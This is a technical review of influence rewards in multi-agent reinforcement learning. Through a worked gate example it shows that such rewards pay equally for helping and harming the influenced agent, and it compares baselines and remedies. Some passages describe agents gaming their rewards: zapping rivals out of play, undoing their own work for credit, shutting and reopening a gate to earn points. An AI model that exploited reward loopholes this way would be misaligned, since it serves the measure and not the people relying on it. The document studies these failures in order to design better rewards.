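# Restricting influence rewards to influence that benefits the influenced agent

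## What influence rewards pay for, and why a restriction was proposed

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An influence reward is extra reward that a designer gives one agent for having a causal effect on another. Researchers introduced influence rewards to help agents coordinate, and the rewards did so in some experiments. But changing an agent's behaviour can leave that agent better or worse off, and the best-known influence reward is the same in both cases. Researchers have therefore proposed rewarding only influence that benefits the influenced agent, or at least does it no harm.

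The influencer is the agent that receives the influence reward, and the influenced agent is the one whose behaviour or outcome the influencer changes. In some experiments every agent has both roles at once.

### Returns, policies and social dilemmas

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from it.

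*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) describes the Markov game, the standard extension of reinforcement learning to several agents. The agents' joint action changes the state of the environment, and each agent receives its own reward, which may depend on what every agent did. No agent faces a stable environment, because the others keep learning too. The setting is called mixed-motive when the agents' rewards neither coincide nor cancel out, and in such settings influence can help one agent and hurt another.

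Most work on influence rewards uses sequential social dilemmas, a kind of mixed-motive game. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) studied games in which cooperation is a way of behaving over many steps, rather than a single choice as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software suite of such games, gives the formal test. Everyone must earn more reward when all cooperate than when all defect, and more than a cooperator earns among defectors. But an individual must earn more by defecting than by cooperating, either when few others cooperate (the "fear" case) or when many do (the "greed" case).

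Two of these games come up often. In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only while some agent keeps a nearby river clean. An agent cannot harvest while it cleans, so each earns more if others do the cleaning. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when more apples remain nearby. An agent that strips a patch gains immediately, but the patch then stays bare for everyone. The versions used in the early influence experiments also gave each agent a fining beam, which takes 1 point from the agent that fires it and 50 from any agent it hits.

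Selfish learners do badly at both games. In the *SocialJax* tests, agents that learned only from their own rewards scored 0 in Cleanup, while agents that shared part of their rewards averaged 1,780. The games are also hard for much more capable systems. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had eight recent language models play extended versions with hidden rules. No team kept the Harvest orchard alive through a full trial, and in Cleanup, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on.

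### A reward for changing what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the influence reward as a way into these dilemmas. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. Its formula for the influencer's total reward at each step is

r = αe + βc

Here e is the extrinsic reward, the points from the game itself, and c is the influence reward. The designer sets the weights α and β.

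Computing c starts from a counterfactual question: what would the other agent have done if the influencer had acted differently in this same situation? Suppose the influencer took action a in situation s, and the influenced agent now picks its own action b with probability p(b | a, s). Swap a for each alternative a′ that the influencer might have taken, and note the response each would have drawn. Then average those responses, weighting each by how likely the influencer was to take that alternative:

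p(b | s) = Σ p(b | a′, s) p(a′ | s), summed over a′

This average is the influenced agent's behaviour with the influencer's actual choice left out. The influence reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, between the actual response and the average one:

c = Σ p(b | a, s) ln [ p(b | a, s) / p(b | s) ], summed over b

The influence reward, c, is zero if the influencer's action made no difference to the other agent's response, and grows as that response moves away from the average. It is measured in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. Averaged over everything the influencer might do, c equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. With several influenced agents, the influencer receives the sum of the rewards for each.

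The formula for c uses only the probabilities of actions. It measures policy influence, the shift in what the other agent is likely to do, and has no term for what either agent gains. Jaques and colleagues had a good reason to leave gains out. Earlier methods for getting agents to cooperate often let them see one another's rewards, which is a lot to assume of agents that train separately. An influencer that needs only to watch or predict actions avoids that assumption, but it also can't tell whether its influence helps or harms the other agent.

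### What the experiments found

In Experiment I, Jaques and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C, then a widely used learning algorithm, and gave the influence reward to some of them. These influencers acted first at each step, and the other agents saw their actions before choosing, so influence ran in only one direction. They computed the reward using the influenced agents' response probabilities, taken directly from those agents' neural networks. In a later version, each influencer instead learned its own model of the other agents.

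Plain A3C groups reached a final collective reward of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest, while groups with influencers reached 190 and 1,073. A control group that could see the others' actions but received no reward for influence scored in between. In one high-scoring Cleanup run, the single influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movement signalled that apples had appeared outside a neighbour's field of view. When the neighbour adjusted its plans, the influencer collected influence reward. This influence benefited the neighbour, which learned where the apples were.

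The scores need careful interpretation because they come from the best settings found in a random search, with five random seeds each. The best Cleanup setting also gave the influence reward to the influenced agents, rewarding them for responding. Both winning settings used a measure other than the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the shift in probabilities, although the authors report that the choice made little difference.

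There is a larger difficulty for anyone who wants to read these results as proof of benefit: a group total can rise while some members lose. Jaques and colleagues discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because a missing competitor makes the orchard easier to sustain and pushes the total up. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes a harsher route to the same outcome, in a version of Harvest where agents can *Gossip Agents* (2026)

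 temporarily remove one another from play with a time-out beam. Agents there first explore, then strip the orchard, and finally learn to zap their rivals, after which the remaining few harvest sustainably. Zapping a rival out of the game is influence too. In favour of the influence reward, its groups still came out ahead when Jaques and colleagues weighted the totals by how equally the agents had shared the apples.

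Later comparisons found smaller gains. In *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (2023), Xiang, Cross and colleagues rewarded every agent for influencing whichever others it could see. In Cleanup, these agents scored only marginally better than agents with no bonus and about the same as agents with a curiosity bonus, which rewards reaching situations the agent predicts badly. In Harvest, most methods scored about the same. However, Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, far fewer than in the original work. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) reports a Cleanup score of 200 for the original influence agents after 300 million steps.

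A smaller test by Jaques and colleagues, called Box Trapped, bears more directly on who benefits. One agent is locked in a box. The other can use a special action to open the box, or it can eat from an endless supply of apples outside. After training, a plain A3C agent never opened the box, while an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of runs, usually within the first few steps. Its influence reward spiked when the box opened.

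The result shows that the reward can produce help that an agent would not otherwise give, but it cannot show that the reward favours help over harm, because the environment offers no harmful action of comparable effect. If the second agent started out free and the first could shut it in the box, doing so would also change what the second agent did next, and the formula would reward that too.

### Influence that does harm

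Jaques and colleagues warn that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way", and that cooperation may depend on the task and on the balance between the two rewards. They make an exception for influence through messages that the listener is free to ignore. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) write in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* that an agent receives the reward for its causal effect on others' actions "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets".

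Measures of influence have served different purposes. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) designed a hostile video-game character around empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what happens to it next. The character tries to reduce the player's empowerment. It also tries to keep its own actions relevant to the player's future, so that when it can do no damage now, it stays in a position to do some later. This second aim closely resembles an influence reward. *PIMAEX* (2025) uses influence to encourage exploration by having agents reward their peers for leading them to situations they have not met before.

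Language models raise the same concern. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) warns that a reward for persuasion may increase a model's influence over behaviour without making the resulting beliefs any truer. A measure of changed behaviour would count a change even if the listener acted on a false belief.

### The gate example

A small example, created for this report and not taken from a published experiment, shows exactly how influence differs from benefit. Agent A can Open or Block a gate, and does each half the time. Agent B then goes right or left. B goes right with probability 0.9 after Open and 0.1 after Block. B receives a reward of 10 for going right and 0 for going left.

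Averaged over A's two actions, B goes right half the time. The influence reward for Open is therefore

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

For Block, the 0.9 and the 0.1 trade places and the sum is the same.

| A's action | Chance that B goes right | A's influence reward | B's expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.9 | 0.368 | 9 |
| Block | 0.1 | 0.368 | 1 |

B is eight points better off if A chooses Open, but A's influence reward is the same either way. So if A has any private reason to keep B out, such as a few apples behind the gate, A will keep B out.

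The tie also depends on A's habits. Suppose A comes to open the gate nine times in ten, while B responds as before. B now goes right 82 per cent of the time on average, so Open barely moves it from the average and earns A only 0.025 nats. Block has become the surprising action and earns 1.238, about fifty times as much. An A that always opened would earn no influence reward at all, since its actual choice and its average choice would be the same. The formula pays for departures from habit, and when the habit is a helpful one the departure is harmful. (For an A that usually blocks, the arithmetic favours opening.)

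### Three families of remedy

The quantity missing from the gate example is the last column of the table. Jaques and colleagues suggest a way to account for it in their closing section, under the name "empathy". An agent would use the same counterfactual method to work out how its own choices affect the other agent's value function, which gives that agent's expected return. It would then measure its effect on how well B can expect to fare, rather than on what B does. This effect is usually called value influence, and *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) computes it from the other agent's expected returns.

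One family of remedies builds on that suggestion with a benefit condition, which is any rule that rewards or permits influence only when the influenced agent gains from it, or at least does not lose. Under such a rule, A would receive a bonus for Open but not for Block. The influencer, or whoever computes its reward, then needs an estimate of B's expected return. It also needs a baseline to compare B's outcome with, because B can gain relative to one alternative and lose relative to another.

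Other designers add a social reward and leave the influence reward unchanged. A prosocial reward rises with the rewards of other agents. Inequity aversion penalises an agent for earning less, or more, than others. If A received a tenth of B's reward, it would get 0.9 for Open and 0.1 for Block, on top of the influence reward. This favours Open, but A would still receive the full influence reward of 0.368 for Block, and a private gain of more than 0.8 from blocking would make it prefer Block again.

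Constraints modelled on consent depend instead on whether the influenced agent could have refused. The exception that Jaques and colleagues made for messages is similar, because a listener that can ignore a message without losing anything has some protection even if nobody measures its welfare. B has no such protection at the gate unless it can decline to respond to A's move and knows enough about what lies to the right to judge when to do so.

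## Measuring how one agent changes another's expected return

Value influence is the influenced agent's expected return after the influencer acts, minus that agent's expected return at a baseline. At the gate, where A opens or blocks and B then goes right or left, the value influence of A's action a in situation s is

VI(a) = Q(s, a) − baseline

Here Q(s, a) is B's action-value, the return B can expect if A takes action a now and both agents then carry on as usual. Q(s, a) is 9 for Open and 1 for Block. Unlike the influence reward, which has no sign, value influence is positive when A's action leaves B better off than the baseline and negative when it leaves B worse off.

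The sign of one agent's effect on another's expected return depends on the baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) states that good and bad have meaning only relative to "a reference for comparison". Designers have used three such baselines.

### Three baselines

The on-policy baseline is B's expected return averaged over what A usually does:

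baseline = Σ π(a′ | s) Q(s, a′), summed over a′

where π(a′ | s) is the probability that A takes action a′. If A opens half the time, the average is 5, so Open scores +4 and Block −4. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, used the same kind of average in COMA, an algorithm for teams that share one reward, to work out what each member had contributed. Earlier methods compared the team's reward with the reward under some default action, which is often hard to choose. The average removes that choice, but *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) notes that its accuracy rests on an assumption: the agent must have tried each action often enough in the situation at hand.

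The inaction baseline is B's expected return if A did nothing or were absent. Suppose B would go right eight times in ten if the gate were unattended. The baseline is then 8, so Open scores only +1 and Block scores −7.

The initial-state baseline is B's expected return at the start of the episode. If the episode consists only of the gate, this is 5 again. But if B had only a one-in-ten chance of finding the gate, and would otherwise get nothing, the baseline is 0.5.

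| Baseline | B's return at the baseline | Open | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, A opens half the time | 5 | +4 | −4 |
| On-policy, A opens nine times in ten | 8.2 | +0.8 | −7.2 |
| On-policy, A opens one time in ten | 1.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |
| Inaction, B alone expects 8 | 8 | +1 | −7 |
| Initial state, the gate is the whole episode | 5 | +4 | −4 |
| Initial state, B was unlikely to find the gate | 0.5 | +8.5 | +0.5 |

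The on-policy baseline is an average that depends on how A usually acts. If A usually blocks, the baseline falls to 1.8, so A earns a large reward for opening once and loses little by blocking again. An adversary could exploit this, so the agents in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* update their baselines slowly, using many past episodes.

In the last row, even Block has a positive score, because B was lucky to reach the gate at all and the initial-state baseline credits A with that luck. This baseline can also penalize an agent for a change it didn't cause. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) studied agents that are penalized for disturbing their surroundings. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An agent whose penalty used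 the starting state as its baseline took the dish off the belt, because it would otherwise have been penalized when the person ate the sushi, an irreversible change that the agent had no part in.

*Be Considerate* (2021) applies the initial-state baseline directly to other agents' returns. Its rule takes the smaller of the other agent's expected return at the end and its expected return at the start, so A gains nothing by raising B's expected return above its starting value. In the lucky case, the rule gives 0.5 for both Open and Block, so A has no reason to prefer either. The paper also warns that the best plan under such a rule might include doing harm and then just enough good to make up for it.

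An inaction baseline avoids penalizing A for changes that would have happened without it. The designer still has to decide how long the imagined inaction lasts. Krakovna and colleagues found that if the inaction covers the whole episode, an agent may undo its own work. In their example, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back, because the vase would have broken had the agent done nothing. They prefer a stepwise version, which replaces only the agent's latest action with inaction. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* also uses the stepwise version, partly because it gives no penalty to an agent that does nothing.

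The stepwise version must handle delayed effects carefully, or A can earn reward by undoing its own actions. Suppose A shuts the unattended gate at one step and reopens it at the next. If B's expected return after the gate is shut already accounts for A's habit of reopening it, that return is still 8, so shutting the gate scores 0. Reopening it then scores +7, because B would have had only 1 if A had left it shut. A has gained 7 points without improving B's expected return. Krakovna and colleagues handle delayed effects by following both branches forward on the assumption that the agent does nothing more. Under that assumption, shutting the gate scores 1 − 8 = −7, which cancels the +7 for reopening it.

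### Value of Interaction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, developed a measure of this kind, Value of Interaction (VoI), to help teams explore when rewards are rare. They reasoned that states where agents can affect one another often lead to new states. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* later adapted VoI to score single actions.

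VoI compares B's action-value, given both agents' positions and actions, with a counterfactual action-value. This on-policy baseline keeps B's position and action but averages over where A might have been and what A might have done. VoI is the first value minus the second, averaged over everything that happens while the agents follow their policies.

Wang and colleagues then rewrite the difference as two effects:

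VoI = E[ (r − r̄) + γ (1 − p̄/p) V(s′) ]

E is the average over the agents' experience. The first bracket is A's effect on B's immediate reward. In it, r is the reward B receives now, and r̄ is the reward B would receive on average if A's position and action were unknown. The rest of the formula is A's effect on B's next state. The probability of the state B reaches, given what A did, is p, and p̄ is the same probability with A averaged out. If A made that state more likely, p exceeds p̄ and the factor is positive. V(s′) is the return B can expect from that state on, so the formula gives more weight to pushing B towards a valuable state than towards a poor one.

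Suppose that at the gate, going right takes B to a state worth 10 to B and going left takes it to a state worth 0, with no immediate reward and no discounting. A opens half the time, so p̄ for going right is 0.5. When A opens, B goes right nine times in ten, for a score of (1 − 0.5/0.9) × 10 = 4.44. Going left scores 0, so Open averages +4. When A blocks, B goes right one time in ten, for a score of (1 − 0.5/0.1) × 10 = −40, so Block averages −4. Both averages match the direct calculation.

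The agreement fails when A's action makes the outcome certain. Suppose B always goes right after Open and always left after Block. Open then scores (1 − 0.5/1) × 10 = +5, which is correct. But Block scores (1 − 0.5/1) × 0 = 0, although B is 5 points below its average. If the left side were worth 2 instead of 0, Block would even score +1 while leaving B 4 points below average. In the uncertain version, the whole penalty for blocking came from the rare cases where B went right anyway, which never happen here. The derivation divides by p, so it holds only if every next state remains possible whatever A does. In a grid world where each move either succeeds or fails for certain and B's values are never negative, the next-state term can't fall below zero. A designer who wants harm to count should therefore compute the difference in action-values directly.

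VoI also differs from adding B's value to A's reward, a method that Wang and colleagues call plusV. If B's expected return were 5 whatever A did, plusV would add 5 to A's reward, while VoI would add nothing. Wang and colleagues object that B's value includes the results of B's own exploration, which A had no part in and which makes A's reward noisy. Another problem is that plusV adds B's expected future return at every step, so A receives credit for the same future reward repeatedly until B obtains it.

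### Information against value in exploration

Wang and colleagues compared two exploration bonuses. The first, EITI (exploration via information-theoretic influence), is log(p/p̄), which measures how much A changed the probability of B's next state, regardless of that state's value. At the gate, B's next state is the side B chose, so EITI averages 0.368 for Open and for Block, the same as the influence reward. The second, EDTI (exploration via decision-theoretic influence), uses VoI.

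They tested both in grid worlds with episodes of 300 steps, using five random seeds:

- **Pass.** Two agents start in one room, and a door to the next room opens only while someone stands on a switch. There is one switch in each room. The team earns 1,000 points when both agents are through, so one must hold the door for the other and then receive the same help.
- **Secret-Room.** A large room leads to three small ones, and only one of these holds the reward. The map has six pairings of a switch with a door it opens, but only two of them matter.
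- **Push-Box.** Two agents must push a heavy box to the wall, and it moves only if both push the same way at once.
- **Island.** Two agents can collect nine treasures worth 10 points each, or attack a beast worth 300 that is too strong for either alone. A larger version has four agents and a stronger beast.

On Pass, agents trained with EITI and EDTI learned the solution well before those trained with the alternatives. Agents trained with the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues plus a curiosity bonus did not learn it. EITI identified the switches and the door within 100 training updates, while EDTI took about 2,100 because it first had to learn the value of B's states. On Secret-Room, EDTI did better. After 7,400 updates it had identified the two useful pairings and its agents scored higher, while EITI still did not distinguish among the three doors. Wang and colleagues conclude that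 measuring information works better when every interaction leads to reward, and that measuring value works better when some interactions are useless.

A rerun with the original code supports the second half of that conclusion more clearly than the first. *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained both methods for up to 500 million steps on versions of these tasks with rare rewards and compared them with its own method, CMAE, which gives agents shared exploration goals instead of influence bonuses.

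| Task and target success rate | EITI, million steps | EDTI, million steps | CMAE, million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, 80% | 384 | 381 | 2.4 |
| Secret-Room, 80% | 448 | 382 | 2.4 |
| Push-Box, 80% | 307 | 160 | 2.3 |
| Island, 20% | 480 | 322 | 7.5 |

EDTI was faster than EITI on three tasks and about as fast on Pass. Both needed roughly 40 to 190 times as many steps as CMAE, partly because they gathered more than 16,000 steps of experience between updates. Shorter intervals between updates did not help when tested on Secret-Room in the rerun. EITI and EDTI are therefore mainly of historical interest as exploration methods, but they remain useful as a direct comparison between measuring influence and measuring its value.

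That comparison provides little evidence about protecting one agent from another, because all the tasks were fully cooperative. The agents shared every point from the game, so an influencer that lost its teammate points lost the same points itself. During training, each agent also had access to its teammates' states, actions, rewards and value functions, which agents in a mixed-motive setting would usually have to estimate.

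The "value" in EDTI also included a curiosity bonus, as well as task success. The bonus shrank with the square root of the number of visits to a state, so the hundredth visit earned a tenth as much as the first. Early in training, A could therefore raise B's value just by sending B somewhere unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues wanted this effect because it spread exploration across the team, and they expected the measure to favor useful interactions as the novelty wore off. But reaching an unfamiliar state does not in itself make B better off, so an increase in this value does not necessarily show that A's influence benefited B.

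Some recent methods filter influence by its value to the team rather than to the influenced agent. *MAGIC* (2026) predicts how teammates' futures would differ if one agent had acted otherwise, then adjusts the resulting bonus by the team's advantage, meaning how much better the team's prospects are than expected. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) rewards a team for changes that affect how its opponents respond in simulated battles. Because some influence does not improve performance, it also weights each feature of the situation by how strongly the team's value depends on it. The weight is an absolute value, so it omits the direction of that dependence, and the influenced agents are opponents the team is trying to beat. This kind of filter removes useless influence but does not protect the influenced agent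 from harm.

### Why value influence amounts to a reward for the other's return

With an on-policy baseline, value influence always averages to zero over the influencer's own policy, because the baseline is itself the average of Q(s, a) over A's actions. At the gate, an A that opens half the time scores +4 and −4 equally often. An A that opens nine times in ten averages 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 7.2 = 0. An A that always opens or always blocks also averages zero. Average value influence therefore can't be used to judge which of two finished policies treats B better.

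The value influence reward can still teach A to open the gate, because learning algorithms hold the baseline fixed while they adjust the policy. Let x be the probability that A opens the gate. B's expected return is then 9x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 8x. With the baseline fixed at b, A's average value influence is 1 + 8x − b, which increases with x at a rate of 8 for any b. A reward equal to B's return would also increase at a rate of 8, so it would give A the same incentive to open the gate. If the algorithm instead updated the baseline with every change in x, b would equal 1 + 8x. A's average value influence would then be zero for every x, and the reward would give A no incentive to open the gate.

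The general proof takes one line. The gradient, which is the direction in which learning moves the policy, contains the baseline only in the term

b Σ ∇π(a | s) = b ∇ Σ π(a | s) = b ∇1 = 0

Subtracting a baseline leaves the policy gradient unchanged because the probabilities of A's actions always add up to 1, so changing A's policy cannot change their sum. The baseline may depend on the situation but not on the action A has just chosen. Foerster and colleagues proved that the gradient is unchanged for a team's shared return. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, derived the gradient of one agent's return with respect to another agent's policy and used the same argument to show that a baseline leaves it unchanged. For agents whose actions are tokens or turns in a conversation, *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent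 Collaboration* (2026) gives the matching condition that the baseline must be independent of what the agent did in the current run.

The result carries over to long episodes if the baseline is on-policy. On average, A's value influence at step t is

rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where r is B's reward and V is B's expected return under A's old policy. In the discounted sum over the episode, each intermediate V appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and all of them cancel. What remains is B's actual return minus the return B expected at the start. A's choices during the episode cannot alter that starting expectation, so A is in effect working for B's return.

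With a stepwise inaction baseline, the terms no longer cancel, and the sum includes an extra reward for every situation in which B does better with A's usual behaviour than it would if A did nothing. A could therefore earn 7 points by shutting the gate and reopening it. Under the on-policy baseline, an A that always reopened the gate would earn nothing for doing so.

One of the simpler methods in Wang and colleagues' experiments illustrates the equivalence. Its bonus includes the effect on immediate reward but not the effect on the next state. The baseline drops out of the bonus's gradient, leaving each agent with an ordinary share of its teammate's curiosity bonus. Agents trained this way learned to solve Pass, though much more slowly than with EITI or EDTI.

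A baseline can still speed up learning by reducing noise. In four StarCraft battle scenarios, Foerster and colleagues compared COMA with a version that replaced its counterfactual baseline with the ordinary value of the situation. COMA won 87, 81, 82 and 47 per cent of battles on average, against 83, 71, 76 and 39 per cent for the other version.

Because of this equivalence, a designer who rewards A for value influence, counting both gains and losses, is only giving A a stake in B's return. With a weight of 0.1 on value influence, A has the same incentives at the gate as if it received a tenth of B's reward, whichever baseline in the table the designer picks. The choice of baseline changes A's incentives at the gate once the designer rewards gains without penalizing losses. If Block's negative score becomes zero, Open's unweighted lead over Block falls from 8 points to 4 with the on-policy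 baseline of 5, and to 1 with the inaction baseline of 8.

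## Ways of tying the influence bonus to the other agent's gain

A designer who wants to reward A only for helping B must decide how B's gain enters the bonus formula. The table lists five simple designs. PI is policy influence, the shift in the probabilities of B's actions. VI is value influence, the change in B's expected return from a baseline, and r is B's reward. The last two columns give A's average bonus at the gate when A opens it half the time and the on-policy baseline is 5.

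| Design | Bonus | Open | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace policy influence with value influence | VI | +4 | −4 |
| Multiply policy influence by B's reward | PI × r | 3.31 | 0.37 |
| Gate: pay for policy influence only if B gains | PI if VI > 0, otherwise 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Clip: pay for gains and ignore losses | max(0, VI) | 4 | 0 |
| Charge for losses and ignore gains | min(0, VI) | 0 | −4 |

The gate calculations in this section are this reference's own and do not come from the cited papers.

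Replacing policy influence with value influence gives A a stake in B's return, because B's losses count as well as its gains. *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021) uses the same idea. Its influencer learns how repeatedly taking a given action in a given situation would change other agents' action-values, and adjusts its choices to help them reach their goals faster. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* multiplies value influence by a running balance of what the other agent has done to the influencer, so it can also reward harming that agent. The other four designs each treat gains and losses differently, or don't measure them.

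### Multiplying influence by the other agent's reward

*PIMAEX* combines three kinds of influence reward in one formula. For each agent A, the bonus is

Σ [ α·PI + β·PI·r + γ·VI ], summed over the other agents

The α term is the original influence reward, and the γ term is close to the Value of Interaction. (Here γ is a weight, not the discount factor.) The β term is new and gives A a share of each peer's reward, in proportion to A's influence on what that peer did.

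The formula allows several measures of policy influence. The best agents trained with the β term used a pointwise measure, ln[p(b | a) / p(b)], where b is the action B took. The measure is positive if A made that action more likely and negative if A made it less likely. If A blocks the gate and B gets through anyway, A receives a penalty. On average, this measure gives A +5.29 for Open and −1.61 for Block. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the table uses, is never negative, so it gives A a bonus for Block too.

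But neither measure compares B's reward with what B would have received otherwise. Suppose B receives 10 on either side of the gate. A's choice then changes where B goes but not B's return, so value influence is zero. The β term still gives A a bonus of 0.368 × 10 = 3.68 for either action, and the amount is the same under both measures because the pointwise measure averages to the divergence. More generally, adding a constant c to all of B's rewards adds c × PI to A's average bonus. A therefore gets the largest bonus by influencing agents that are already doing well, whether or not it helps them.

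A can also be rewarded for harming B. If the left side is worth 5 to B and the right side 10, blocking lowers B's expected return from 9.5 to 5.5. With the pointwise measure, A still receives about +1.04, because A made B more likely to go left and going left gives B some reward.

Negative rewards cause the opposite problem. Many environments give agents a negative reward for every step, so suppose B receives 0 for going right and −10 for going left. B's preferences are the same as before. With the divergence, Open now earns A −0.37 and Block earns A −3.31, so A does best by not influencing B at all. Subtracting B's usual reward before multiplying would fix both problems. At the original gate, Open would then earn 0.368 × (9 − 5) = 1.47 and Block would earn −1.47. The β term also counts only B's immediate reward, so it would reward A for luring B into a small gain that leads to a larger loss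 later.

### The Consume/Explore experiment

*PIMAEX* tested the three terms in a four-agent game called Consume/Explore. Each agent has its own production line, which adds one item every ten steps to a store that holds up to ten. Consuming an item earns 1 point. Exploring earns no immediate points, but every 2,000 successful explorations raise everyone's production by one item per cycle, up to five items. An exploration is certain to succeed only if at least two agents explore at once. Each episode lasts 5,000 steps.

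The agents influenced one another by sending messages. The experiment compared agents with no bonus, agents with a curiosity bonus, and curious agents that also had one of the three influence terms. Each type trained for ten million steps with each of three random seeds, and then played 600 evaluation episodes in total.

Agents with no bonus got worse as training went on. Curious agents did better, and adding any one of the influence terms improved the group's total return further. The β term gave the highest total return and the least variation between episodes. However, agents with the α term, which rewards influence alone, explored most within an episode.

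The β result is weak evidence that rewarding benefit works, because the best β agents did not use B's task reward. B's reward in the formula is a weighted sum of game points and a novelty bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The best β and γ agents both gave game points a weight of 0 and novelty a weight of 1, so messages that led a peer somewhere new earned a bonus even if the peer consumed nothing as a result. Novelty and game points can also conflict. Early in training, the curious agents pursued novelty and scored low in the game.

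The group's total return also doesn't show how the agents divided the work. In the β groups, agents 2 and 4 mostly consumed and rarely explored, while agents 1 and 3 did more of the exploring. Under a novelty bonus, that exploring would count as a benefit to agents 1 and 3, regardless of which agents consumed the extra items.

In any case, agents in this game had little reason to do harm. Even at the highest production level, an agent has only five items to consume in every ten steps. It can use the other five steps to explore, since these experiments set the penalty for a failed exploration to zero. The part of each network that chose messages was trained only on the influence bonus, with zero weight on the sender's own points and curiosity. Senders therefore had no private reason to mislead listeners, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus would outweigh such a reason.

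### Paying only when the other agent gains

Gating and clipping both give A a bonus when B gains and nothing when B loses, but they set the size of the bonus differently. A clipped bonus grows with B's gain. Under gating, B's gain determines only whether A receives a bonus, and the size depends on how much A changes B's behaviour. A can therefore receive a larger gated bonus for redirecting B completely for a tiny gain than for changing B's behaviour slightly for a large one. If A gives B an apple and B behaves exactly as before, the gated bonus is zero even though B gained.

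With an on-policy baseline, both designs have a more serious fault. Let p be the probability that A opens the gate, which puts the baseline at 1 + 8p. The value influence of each action is

Open: 9 − (1 + 8p) = 8(1 − p)

Block: 1 − (1 + 8p) = −8p

Clipping turns the negative score for Block into zero. A opens with probability p, so the clipped bonus averages

p × 8(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0 = 8p(1 − p)

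This average is highest at p = 0.5. A earns no bonus if it always opens, but averages 2 points per visit from the bonus if it blocks half the time. Blocking keeps B's expectations low, and A then receives a bonus for exceeding them.

For the gated bonus, B's average probability of going right is 0.1 + 0.8p, so the average is

p × { 0.9 ln[0.9/(0.1 + 0.8p)] + 0.1 ln[0.1/(0.9 − 0.8p)] }

It peaks near p = 0.34, when A blocks about two times in three.

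| How often A opens | Clipped bonus for Open | Clipped bonus, average | Gated bonus for Open | Gated bonus, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.20 | 0.72 | 1.238 | 0.124 |
| 34% | 5.28 | 1.80 | 0.611 | 0.208 |
| 50% | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.368 | 0.184 |
| 75% | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.116 | 0.087 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.025 | 0.023 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Whether A learns to block depends on the learning method. Evolutionary search, for example, compares whole policies by the total reward they collect. If those totals differ only in the bonus, the search will favour an A that blocks half the time under clipping, or two-thirds of the time under gating.

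Most reinforcement learning algorithms instead hold the baseline fixed while they adjust the policy. At any baseline, Open earns a positive bonus and Block earns zero, so A shifts towards opening. The baseline then rises and the bonus for Open shrinks, but it stays above zero until A always opens. If nothing else affects A's reward, this kind of learner ends up with the right behaviour.

Clipping causes trouble when A has a private reason to block. Suppose blocking earns A 2 points from apples behind the gate. Under clipping, A prefers Open only while 8(1 − p) is greater than 2, or p is below 0.75. Above that, the bonus is too small to outweigh the apples, and A drifts back towards blocking. It settles at opening three times in four, which leaves B with an average return of 7 instead of 9. Because the clipped bonus ignores B's losses, it discourages blocking less as A becomes more reliably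 helpful. With unclipped value influence, Open always leads Block by 8 points, so the same A would open every time.

### Baselines that do not depend on habit

An inaction baseline removes this fault because it doesn't depend on how often A opens. If B would expect 8 at an unattended gate, a clipped bonus is 1 for Open and 0 for Block. The average bonus is then p, so A does best by always opening. But the incentive is weak, because a private gain from blocking outweighs it if the gain is more than 1, compared with 8 for the unclipped version.

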